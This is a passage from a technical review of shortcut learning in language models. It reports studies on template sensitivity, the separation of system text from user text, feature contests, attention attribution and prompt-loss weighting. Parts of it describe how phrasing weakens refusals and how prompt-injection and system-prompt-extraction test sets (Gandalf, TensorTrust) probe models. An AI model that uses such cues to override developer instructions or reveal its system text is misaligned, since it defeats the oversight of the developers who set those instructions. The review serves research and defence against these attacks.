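To look for the effect in models they had not trained, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, an instruction-tuning dataset that fits its examples into a fixed set of templates. For each example, they tried all the templates in their original wording. They counted the templates that led to a correct answer as in-domain for that example and the rest as cross-domain, then tested reworded versions of both. These are the scores with synonyms, on judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and on natural language inference (E-SNLI):

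| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The drops are large for three of the four models, but the procedure would produce a drop even without any link between templates and tasks. Suppose a model fails on certain phrasings for unrelated reasons, and 90% of the time it gets the synonym version of a prompt right if it got the original right, and wrong if it got the original wrong. It would then score 0.9 on the in-domain group, which contains only prompts whose originals it answered correctly, and 0.1 on the cross-domain group, which contains only prompts whose originals it got wrong. The results show that the models are sensitive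 to phrasing, but can't establish whether a link between templates and tasks is the cause.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these datasets. The samples also seem to have been small. All of GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of one eighth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests averages over very few items. The tests did not include any reasoning models.

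The same study found that some sentence templates from unrelated training tasks made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A learned link between phrasing and task can therefore weaken safety training as well as reduce accuracy.

### Telling system text from user text

A cue can also concern which part of the prompt the model should obey. Chat systems usually join text from several sources into one prompt, with special markers to show where each part begins. The developer writes the system text, which sets the model's task, and the person using the product supplies the user text. If the developer instructs the model to translate the user text, and that text contains a request for a poem, the model should translate the request instead of writing the poem.

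Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether models trained to distinguish system text from user text really use the boundary between them. (A different group ran the noisy arithmetic experiment.) They first tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned to give system text priority. In each of 50 test cases, the system text told the model to refuse certain requests, and the user made such a request. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore those limits, either in the user text or in the system text.

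| | Refused with the added instruction in the user text | Refused with the added instruction in the system text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Only the developer has the authority to lift the limits, so a model's response should depend on where the instruction appears. The model's responses did depend on this to some extent before fine-tuning, but almost never afterwards. The user column alone doesn't show this change, because both models seem to obey the right text there. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to refuse whenever it saw an instruction of this type. It's unclear how often an ideal model would comply when the instruction is in the system text, though, since that text contradicts itself.

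For a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples with 50 different system instructions. In every example, a model could read the user text either as material to work on or as a request. In one, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should answer "Hypothetical" rather than write an essay about immortality.

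After this training, the model did much better on four sets of user messages, collected from online games, that were meant to make a model abandon or reveal its system text. None of these messages resembled the training data, so the model could not have memorised them. Wang and colleagues still found two shortcuts.

One shortcut was the type of task. Swapping the system text and the user text left the responses largely the same. After the swap, the question about living forever is the instruction and the request to classify it is only data, but the model would still tend to answer "Hypothetical". It had learned which kinds of sentence were instructions in the training data, such as requests to classify, summarise or check grammar, and it followed them wherever they appeared.

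Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding swapped examples to the training data, with responses that ignored the new user text. The same sentence then appeared sometimes as an instruction and sometimes as data, so the type of task no longer showed which it was. Scores rose on all four sets, in one case from 33% to 96%.

The other shortcut appeared when they put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system text. A reader would see no change in what the model should do. But in a test where the model had to check for a password, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% as soon as they added the first such sentences. Putting them after the main instruction did much less harm.

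To test whether distance from the start was responsible, the researchers changed the distance without adding any meaningful text. In one version they inserted blank lines. In another they changed only the position numbers, which a transformer uses to locate each token in the prompt. With both changes, the model gradually stopped treating the main instruction as an instruction. The second version gives unusually direct evidence that the model relied on distance as a cue, because it changed nothing else.

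### Changing the position numbers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the markers between system text and user text were too weak a signal, and that the model used other signals because they were easier to learn. Training the markers' own representations made little difference. So they added a gap to the position numbers. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k + 1$. In their method it has position

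$$k + 1 + d,$$

where $d$ is 256 or 512. With $d = 512$, system text that ends at position 8 is followed by user text that starts at position 521. The order within each part stays the same, but every user token now has a position that is far from all the system tokens.

This table shows the percentage of messages Llama handled correctly in each of the four sets:

| Message set | Before training | Original data | Original data with position gap | Data with swapped examples |
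|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped Llama on three of the four sets and a second model, Gemma-2-9B, on the two where Gemma had room to improve. But the swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did, by 34 and 35 points on the last two sets.

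The gap was more useful against the second shortcut. When Wang and colleagues combined it with the swapped examples, both Llama and Gemma became less sensitive to extra sentences at the start than models trained on the same data without the gap. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell slightly, from 98% without the gap to 96–97% with it.

Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because adding examples fixes only the shortcuts that someone has already found. Their concern is reasonable, since the swapped examples removed one shortcut and left the other. The gap is itself a surface feature of the prompt, but the software that assembles the prompt can put it at the boundary every time, in use as well as in training. The gap would then fail to mark the boundary only if the software made a mistake.

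### Which of two features a model learns

In August 2026, researchers tried to find out which feature a model learns when two fit the training data equally well. They ran 1,326 contests between pairs drawn from 37 features of text, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

In one experiment, every passage of computer code was in Spanish and every passage of prose was in English. The model learned to label the Spanish code X and the English prose Y. Given Spanish prose and English code in the test, it labelled the passages by language rather than by whether they were code. The other features tested included formal style, a planted word, capital letters, harmful advice and false statements. Other language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended features.

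The researchers measured each contest by the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Let $D(A, B)$ be the average log-odds in favour of feature $A$ on the test passages. They found that a single number $s$ for each feature, which they call its strength, predicted the results fairly well:

$$D(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers estimated the strengths with one pair left out, the strengths predicted the winner of that pair's contest 92.4% of the time. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ also beat $C$ in 98.4% of cases.

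The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, flattery of the user and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So the features a developer would most want a model to detect tended to be weaker than features of the writing. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, all of these features were stronger, with harmful advice increasing the most.

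To explain the strengths, the researchers looked at how much each feature changed the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on those numbers while the model itself stays fixed. Let $a$ be the average change in activations when feature $A$ is present, and $b$ the change for feature $B$. In training the two always occur together, so the classes differ by $a + b$, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A test passage with $A$ but not $B$ then gets the score

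$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)\cdot(a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2\right).$$

The score is positive when $A$ changes the activations more than $B$ does, so the probe follows the feature with the larger effect. The same rule explains why the cue led by $8k$ in the earlier two-feature model, since the inputs had sizes 3 and 1, and $3^2 - 1^2 = 8$.

This account predicted the probes' results well but was less accurate for fine-tuning, which changes the activations as training proceeds. The size of the change, averaged over the whole passage, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a feature's strength in fine-tuning. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the change was measured at the last token before the answer. A planted word has little effect on most of the passage, but the model can still come to rely on it if attention carries it to the place where the model answers. Gradient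 starvation would then help keep the weaker feature weak. Other researchers also found that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of sample answers, were more likely to use features that were easy to extract after pretraining.

Three changes to the training made models rely more on the weaker feature. Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved most of the fine-tuned models towards it. So did adding counterexamples, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The third change was to add all the passages of one conflicting type, such as English code, with labels that followed the weaker feature. The model then got the other conflicting type right in 69% of pairs, but this method tended to fail when one feature was much stronger than the other. Training on pairs of prompts that separate wording from meaning uses the same basic idea.

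When the researchers taught the model to behave differently for the two groups, for example cheerfully for one and gloomily for the other, its behavior followed the same feature it had favored when choosing between the labels X and Y. This held for every pair of features they tested in which the model had clearly favored one. The result matters because choosing between two labels is very different from following instructions. The ranking of features from fine-tuning also carried over fairly well to four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

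There were exceptions. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of runs ended with the model giving nearly every passage the same label. For a few pairs of features, the one the model learned depended on how the experimenters matched them. A model learned mood when trained on confident happy passages and hedged sad ones, but confidence when trained on confident sad passages and hedged happy ones. An AI system carried out most of the experiments. The researcher in charge estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account was right and thought at least one of the conclusions was probably wrong.

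### Lost ability that depends on a label

In all the experiments so far, the cue competed with the content. A 2026 test shows how a short label in the prompt can control whether a model seems damaged.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on another model's answers to ordinary chat requests. Some of these models then did much worse on mathematics problems that needed long reasoning, even when the training data contained no mathematics. Their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following simple instructions changed little.

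To check whether the training had caused the loss by damaging the models' parameters in a general way, the researchers trained the models on an equal mix of their own answers, labelled "mode A" in the system text, and the other model's answers, labelled "mode B". In mathematics tests, the loss appeared only under the mode B label, while the same parameters solved the problems about as well as before under mode A.

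This rules out general damage in those models, though a 70-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to do worse in both modes after the researchers retrained all its parameters. Further training on a small number of a model's own earlier answers usually restored most of what it had lost. The researchers tentatively concluded that the models had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly.

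Relying on the label was reasonable, since nothing else in the prompt indicated whose style came next. But a tester who tried only mode A would have found nothing wrong, and an accidental cue could go unnoticed in the same way if nobody thinks to include it in a test.

Developers can also use this dependence on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the training prompts told the model to rely on the link between ambiance and sentiment. Without that instruction at test time, the model relied on the link less, probably because the instruction had already accounted for the behavior during training. The best version of the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers who ran the mode test similarly showed models examples of the other model's answers during training and removed them afterwards. This reduced the damage in two of the models but helped two others less.

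## How trained models answer and what they attend to

A tester looking for shortcuts in a released model has to guess which cues went with which answers in training, build inputs where those cues mislead, and infer the shortcuts from the errors. This is especially true of closed models, whose training data are secret. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also trace which parts of the prompt changed the answer.

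### Word overlap in chat models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a set of natural language inference tests covering six cues. Three are the word-overlap rules from McCoy and colleagues' HANS test set. For the other three, the experimenters edited ordinary MNLI items in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. They added a true but irrelevant phrase containing a negation ("and green is not red"), repeated a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at one end of a sentence, or used another model to rewrite the premise in biblical English.

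These edits lowered the accuracy of most of the eight models in the main comparison. GPT-4 labeled 85.6% of the ordinary items correctly, but only 54.3% of those with the added negation, 67.4% of those with the repeated phrases and 70.0% of those with the biblical premises. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

The overlap sets have two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the hardest set, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" doesn't imply "The student waited". The table shows percent accuracy on this set when the models answered directly and when the prompt asked them to reason step by step first.

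| Model | Direct: follows | Direct: doesn't follow | Average | Reasoning: follows | Reasoning: doesn't follow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 88 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 | 47.2 | 63 | 74.9 | 58.9 | 67 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 48 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 48 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 83.9 | 11.1 | 48 | 48.5 | 71.6 | 60 |

With reasoning, LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy rose by 40.9 points on items where overlap misleads but fell by 42 points on items where overlap gives the right answer, and its average stayed at chance. The paper presents the model as a success for reasoning because of the gain, but reasoning made it answer "follows" less often without helping it tell the two kinds of item apart. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 70B did get better at this.

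Reasoning didn't always help GPT-4 either. In another overlap set, where the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise, its accuracy on the misleading items fell from 73.5% to 61.3% with reasoning. Written reasoning can also contain the shortcut. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that "The professor recommended the bankers" merely restated the premise.

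The effect of scale depended on the prompt. With three worked examples, the accuracy of the 7, 13 and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models on the misleading items in the table's set fell with size, from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6%. Without examples, their scores were 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9%, with no consistent trend. LLaMA-3 70B did much worse than LLaMA-3 8B when both answered directly (11.1% against 40.1%) and slightly better when both reasoned first (71.6% against 68.6%). The paper concludes that larger models rely on shortcuts more unless they reason first, but its figures clearly support this only for prompts with examples. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors.

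### Sensitivity to wording and reliance on a cue

If accuracy falls after a harmless edit, the model is sensitive to wording. To show that it relies on a particular cue, the errors must also favor the label associated with that cue. With the added negation, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 13B answered "contradiction" more often, as we would expect if they linked negation with that label. Repeated phrases and biblical English aren't associated with any label, so the lower scores there may only mean that the sentences were harder to read or that the automatic rewriting changed what some of them meant.

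Every item in the overlap sets pairs sentences that share many words, so a model that relies on overlap makes the same errors as one that simply prefers the answer "follows". With examples in the prompt, the small model ChatGLM3-6B answered "follows" to every item in all three sets. It also scored only 35.6% on ordinary items, so it may simply have preferred that answer. LLaMA-2 13B favoured "follows" on ordinary items too. To separate the two explanations, a tester has to include sentence pairs that share few words.

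Tests that change the meaning need similar care. Song and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4 had to decode text written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common values, and below 3% for every other shift. Changing 13 to 12 alters one number in the instruction and every letter of the correct answer, so GPT-4 failed the half of the two-way test that changes the meaning. But it may have read the 12 correctly and been unable to carry out the decoding. If it had decoded the text with a shift of 13 instead, that would be better evidence that it had ignored the number. The drops that Shaib and colleagues found in released models are ambiguous for related reasons.

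### Whether instruction tuning adds the shortcut

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, compared models with and without instruction tuning to find where the overlap shortcut comes from. They used 1,000 HANS items; overlap gives the right answer on half of them and misleads on the other half. The gap in this table is accuracy on the first half minus accuracy on the second, in percentage points.

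| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 69.5 | none | 50.0 | none |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned) | 72.6 | 54.8 | 75.3 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | not tested | | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 51.3 | 32.5 | 49.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-3 | not tested | | 63.0 | none |
| ChatGPT (tuned) | 72.2 | 26.3 | 75.4 | 15.9 |

Without examples, Flan-T5 answered 72.6% of the items correctly. Since the two halves were equal in size, this works out to every item where overlap helped and only 45% of those where it misled. All three tuned models had large gaps between the halves and their untuned counterparts had almost none, so Sun and colleagues attribute the gaps to the tuning.

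Part of this comparison is weak. A model that guesses at random has no gap, and with examples in the prompt, T5 scored exactly 50% and LLaMA not far above that. Neither LLaMA nor GPT-3 could do the task without examples, so there is no untuned score to compare with Alpaca's and ChatGPT's scores in the first column. ChatGPT may also differ from GPT-3 in more than its tuning. The strongest evidence comes from the two T5 models tested without examples, where the tuned model was only slightly more accurate overall but had a gap of 55 points.

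A second experiment used the same sentences with different prompts. With 64 examples, an ordinary instruction and the answers "Yes" and "No", ChatGPT scored 76.2% with a gap of 24.8 points. When the prompt left out the instruction and used the arbitrary labels "A4" and "B6", it scored 76.1% with a gap of 0.5 points. So the gap depended on the instruction and the answer labels, not on the difficulty of the sentences.

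Sun and colleagues infer that tuning had taught the model to associate the task and word overlap with the answer "Yes", and that the arbitrary labels kept the prompt from triggering this association. A general preference for "Yes" would produce the same result. Telling ChatGPT to consider the meaning and disregard the overlap helped little.

The arbitrary labels lowered the model's score because it had to learn the task from the examples. With only four examples, it scored 58%. Putting the full instruction back into the first example raised the score to 74%, and there was still no gap.

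### Tuning that moves a model away from the prompt

The shortcuts described so far use the prompt or the visible part of the answer. A language model can also predict text from facts stored in its parameters. If those facts are easier to use, training may reduce how much the model uses the prompt.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, observed this in three models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2, Pythia and Mistral. They tuned each model on three ordinary instruction datasets and tested it repeatedly during tuning on prompts whose context (the information supplied with a question) contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. One set of prompts used biographies of 500 real people with the facts altered, and another asked 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events. A third asked the model to give a familiar saying a different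 ending, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Early in tuning, the models followed the context more. Llama-2's accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% on the fictional events and from 40% to 70% on the sayings. Both then fell, while its scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading comprehension kept improving. Its reliance on the context across the conflict sets rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%.

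The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to have caused the fall that followed. Removing training facts that overlapped with the test didn't prevent the fall. Neither did restricting the training data to instructions that came with a context, or telling the model to trust the context.

Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the model doesn't need the context. One example might pair the statement that Emmy loved playing the violin with a question about which instrument she played, and another might do the same for Einstein. The model needs the context to answer the question about Emmy, but it may be able to answer the one about Einstein from its earlier training.

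At first, questions like Emmy's have much higher losses and produce most of the gradient, so the model learns to read the context. As those losses fall, questions about famous people produce a larger share of the gradient. Suppose a batch contains one question about an unknown person, with an error of 0.6, and nine about famous people, with an error of 0.02 each. The first contributes roughly 0.6 to the update, and the other nine contribute roughly 0.18 in total. Once the error on the first has fallen to 0.05, the other nine together contribute more than three times as much as it does. The model can lower its loss on those nine further by recalling facts, so training strengthens recall.

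Goyal and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a one-layer transformer. Attention weights sum to one, so any extra weight on Einstein's name reduces the weight on other tokens, including the rest of the context. In Llama-2, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, although they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

Next-token training does not always push a model's attention towards the prompt. Llama-2's attention moved towards the prompt and then away from it with the same loss and dataset. The direction depended on which examples still had errors and on whether reading the prompt or recalling learned information was the easier way to reduce them.

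*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that models relied more on the prompt in some small artificial tasks as their training contexts got longer. Each training sequence included demonstrations of a rule, so a model could either work the rule out from the demonstrations or store it in its parameters. The experimenters compared performance on tests whose demonstrations supported the stored rule with performance on tests whose demonstrations conflicted with it. For operations on bits and strings, the gap grew steadily with context length, until the models were close to guessing when the demonstrations conflicted. For an arithmetic task the gap stayed the same, and for a shift cipher it changed only at the longest context length.

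The average gradient during training shrank with longer contexts only in the tasks where dependence on the demonstrations grew. This fits the idea that relying on the demonstrations had become an easier way to lower the loss than learning the rule.

Instruction data may also teach models to give the user's text too little weight. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuned models were worse at finding and using information in the user's text when the prompt used the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking. The weakness was thus tied to a familiar format, much as the lost ability in mathematics was tied to the label "mode B". An earlier version of the paper reports that few instructions in three common tuning datasets depend on a supplied context, and suggests that models learn from this to give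 user tokens less weight. Marking the training conversations that did depend on context improved performance on tasks that require context.

Released models can still follow most of what they read. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single supplied passage between 94% and 100% of the time, however certain they were of the answer they had learned. That test included no cue for the learned answer, whereas "Absence makes the heart grow" strongly cues the wrong word. Goyal and colleagues also measured change during tuning, and a model can come to rely less on context while still following most passages.

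### How an actor's name reaches the answer

Tests of behavior leave open how a cue affects the answer inside the network. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced one cue through GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model to classify short extracts from film reviews by writing "A" for negative or "B" for positive. In 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%, they inserted the name of one of two actors. One appeared only in positive reviews, the other only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, each with its original actor and with each of the two planted names. These are the accuracies in percent:

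| Review | Actor from positive reviews | Original actor | Actor from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading actor's name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the drop was 72 points, and the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. The effect was smaller but persisted when an actor sometimes appeared with the other label.

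Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching to find which parts of the network were responsible. They ran the model on a positive review containing the name of the actor from negative reviews, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. Next they repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this moved the prediction back towards "positive", that component carried the effect of the name.

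They measured the effect by the difference between the logits for "A" and "B". A transformer adds up the outputs of its components before computing the logits, so each output $z$ has its own share of that difference:

$$\mathrm{LD}(z) = z \cdot (W_A - W_B),$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two labels. A positive value favours "A".

Three attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers had the largest direct effect, and one had a much larger effect than the other two. At the final token, where the model gives its answer, these heads attended strongly to the actor's name and added a vector that favoured one label. The feed-forward layers, mainly the first, had already added the relevant information to the name's representation. Copying only this route from a run with the misleading name into a run with a neutral name reproduced over half of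 the loss in accuracy on positive reviews, so the route explains much, but not all, of the shortcut.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the whole review. This is partly accurate, because GPT-2 can't look ahead, so its representation of the name already favours a label regardless of the words that follow. But the heads that use this information act at the end of the prompt, when the rest of the review is also available to them. Later words can therefore outweigh the name's contribution, although they can't change it. In the table, the model still got 54% of positive reviews right despite the misleading name.

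### Head-based Token Attribution

The same idea gives a way to search for cues that nobody planted. Head-based Token Attribution first selects the set $H$ of heads whose output at the final token strongly favours either label. It then gives each token $i$ in the prompt the score

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \; \mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1}\, W_{VO}^{\,l,h}\right).$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the final token $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The vector $x_i^{\,l-1}$ represents token $i$ just before that layer, and $W_{VO}^{\,l,h}$ converts it into the information the head would copy. The score is therefore this attention multiplied by how much the copied information favours a label.

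Suppose a head gives an actor's name a weight of 0.4 and the word "dozed" a weight of 0.05. If the vector copied from the name favours "A" by 5 and the one from "dozed" favours "A" by 3, the name scores 2.0 (0.4 × 5) and "dozed" scores 0.15 (0.05 × 3). If the head also gives a weight of 0.5 to a full stop whose vector favours neither label, the full stop gets the most attention but scores zero, so attention weights alone can mislead.

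On one measure, the method separated planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME, an established method. It did better than LIME on a measure of how far apart the two sets of scores were. It needs a single run of the model, while LIME used 3,000 runs on altered copies of each review. In reviews without planted names, the method also picked out numerical ratings. For "4/10" it gave "10" a higher score than "4", since the rating is clear only once the model has read both numbers.

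A token with a high score may not be a shortcut. A model that has processed a sentence's meaning correctly may store the result at the final full stop, which would then get a high score for information that came from the whole sentence.

When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the selected heads, the average drop in accuracy from misleading names shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The model had therefore also learned to judge the text of the reviews, and could do so without these heads. It still relied partly on the shortcut, and was 11 points less accurate on negative reviews containing the actor from positive reviews than on those with their original actors, perhaps because other parts of the network carried the same information.

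This is causal evidence, since the experimenters changed the network and observed the result. But it covers only one kind of cue in a small, old model that had to choose between two labels. A written response of several hundred tokens has no single pair of logits to trace.

### Attention to system instructions

Studies of conflicting instructions are closer to how people use chat models. *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Shi, Wan and colleagues, compared models' attention patterns when the system and user instructions agreed and when they conflicted. For example, the system text might require answers in French while the user demands English. Certain attention heads changed their attention markedly when the instructions conflicted. The models tended to attend more to the user's instruction and the task than to the system text, a tendency Shi and colleagues call attention drift.

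They then fine-tuned only these heads to attend more to the system text. They trained 0.0188% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and report that compliance with system instructions rose by 35.52%. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) uses a similar method for groups of models that work together, training small additions only in the layers that contain such heads.

The amount of attention a model gives the system text is a doubtful measure of how well it follows that text. A model translating a long letter has to attend mostly to the letter, and a short instruction such as "answer in French" can determine the language of every sentence while receiving little attention at each step. What an attention head copies matters as much as how strongly it attends, as with the full stop in the earlier example.

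Interventions are more informative, especially when they include a control. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) scores attention heads by their direct contribution to the logits, much as Eshuijs and colleagues did, and adjusts the selected heads while the model is in use. As a control, the experimenters adjusted heads that the method had not selected. The results were worse than with the selected heads, and in some settings worse than with no adjustment, so the choice of heads mattered. A score that also counts a head's indirect effects through later layers takes more computation and gave about the same results.

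Theory also supports a causal role for attention, at least in a simplified model. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* treats instruction following as a competition between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the context. It proves that increasing attention to the instruction's tokens makes it harder for the context to override the instruction. The proof doesn't show whether the model responds to the instruction's meaning or its wording, because the same tokens carry both.

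### Probes for the cue and the task

A probe can test whether a model's internal representations contain a cue, but the model may represent a cue without using it in its answers. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed a way to tell the difference. At each layer, Singh trained one linear probe to detect the correct label and another to detect the cue. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the directions that the two probes use, the measure is

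$$\frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert},$$

which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. The hypothesis is that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with that of the label.

Singh fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on film reviews with planted cues. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used word overlap in MNLI. When 99% of the training reviews had the capitalization cue, Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue. For Gemma, the figures were 60.2% and 91.8%. The speaker cue reduced accuracy less, and Gemma scored 84.2% after training with it.

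In a separate set of training runs, the measure ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma with capitals, and below 0.01 for both models with the speaker labels. Adding a penalty that pushed the two directions apart raised accuracy by 10 points on unaltered reviews in the capitalization experiment and by 10 points in the overlap experiment, but made no real difference in the speaker experiment.

Singh also tried a common remedy, which is to train a model, find the examples it gets wrong and train again with extra weight on them. In the capitalization experiment, Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong in the first round, so there were almost no examples to give extra weight. The cue had removed nearly all the errors, which also leaves gradient descent with little signal.

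These results warrant caution for several reasons. The penalty's four gains were all exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence, and the main results come from a single random seed. A value of 0.28 means the two directions were still about 74 degrees apart. In the runs that tracked the measure during training, Llama's values for the speaker labels and for word overlap were in about the same range, but the penalty helped with only one of them.

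The contrast between the two planted cues may have a simpler explanation. The standard version of these film reviews is entirely in lower case, which marked positive reviews in the capitalization experiment. If Singh tested the models on those reviews unchanged, a model that relied only on capitalization would have classified every review as positive and scored about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%. The unchanged reviews had no speaker labels, so in the speaker-label experiment no planted cue pointed to the wrong answer.

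## Changing which tokens are scored and whether the instruction is visible

If the training objective causes a shortcut, changing the objective should weaken it. Researchers have tried two fairly simple changes to instruction tuning. One scores the model on the prompt as well as the response. The other hides the instruction while training the model to give a response that follows it.

### Separate weights for prompt and response

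The ordinary loss mask gives every response token a weight of 1 and every prompt token a weight of 0. We can replace these with two adjustable weights, $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_r$. If the prompt has tokens $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the loss, before averaging over tokens, is

$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(p_j \mid p_1, \dots, p_{j-1}) \;-\; \lambda_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

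Ordinary instruction tuning gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 in the loss and response tokens a weight of 1. Setting both weights to 1 gives the pretraining loss on the whole text, and a prompt weight between 0 and 1 is a compromise between the two.

Scoring the prompt gives the model a training signal at every prompt position, even when a cue already makes the response easy to predict. Trainin and colleagues found that this signal was critical for next-token models in the star-graph task. But if a cue and the content always agree in training, a model that uses the cue can reach the same loss on both the prompt and the response as one that uses the content. Scoring the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a lower loss for using the content, and at most it can make the content easier for gradient descent to pick up.

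Developers have good reasons to mask the prompt. They usually want a model that answers users rather than one that writes users' messages. If all tokens were weighted equally, a 900-token prompt with a 100-token response would make up 90% of the scored tokens. The system text is also often identical across thousands of examples, so scoring it trains the model on the same passage repeatedly. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar reason for scoring only the response, which is to use the model's capacity for getting from instruction to answer rather than for modelling the inputs.

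### What scoring the prompt gained

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) set both weights to 1 and left only the fixed tokens of the chat template out of the loss, which they call instruction modelling. (A different Shi led the study of attention drift.) The table compares this method with ordinary tuning for Llama-2-7B. The task score is an average over 18 standard tasks. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares open-ended answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

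| Training data (examples) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, prompt scored | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, prompt scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat (13,533) | 47.18 | 47.84 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
| Less Tydiqa (13,533) | 48.21 | 48.70 | 5.12 | 10.10 |
| Less BBH ICL (13,533) | 48.28 | 49.15 | 36.20 | 44.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly (9,229) | 45.54 | 48.00 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca (5,305) | 45.29 | 47.47 | 16.29 | 19.52 |
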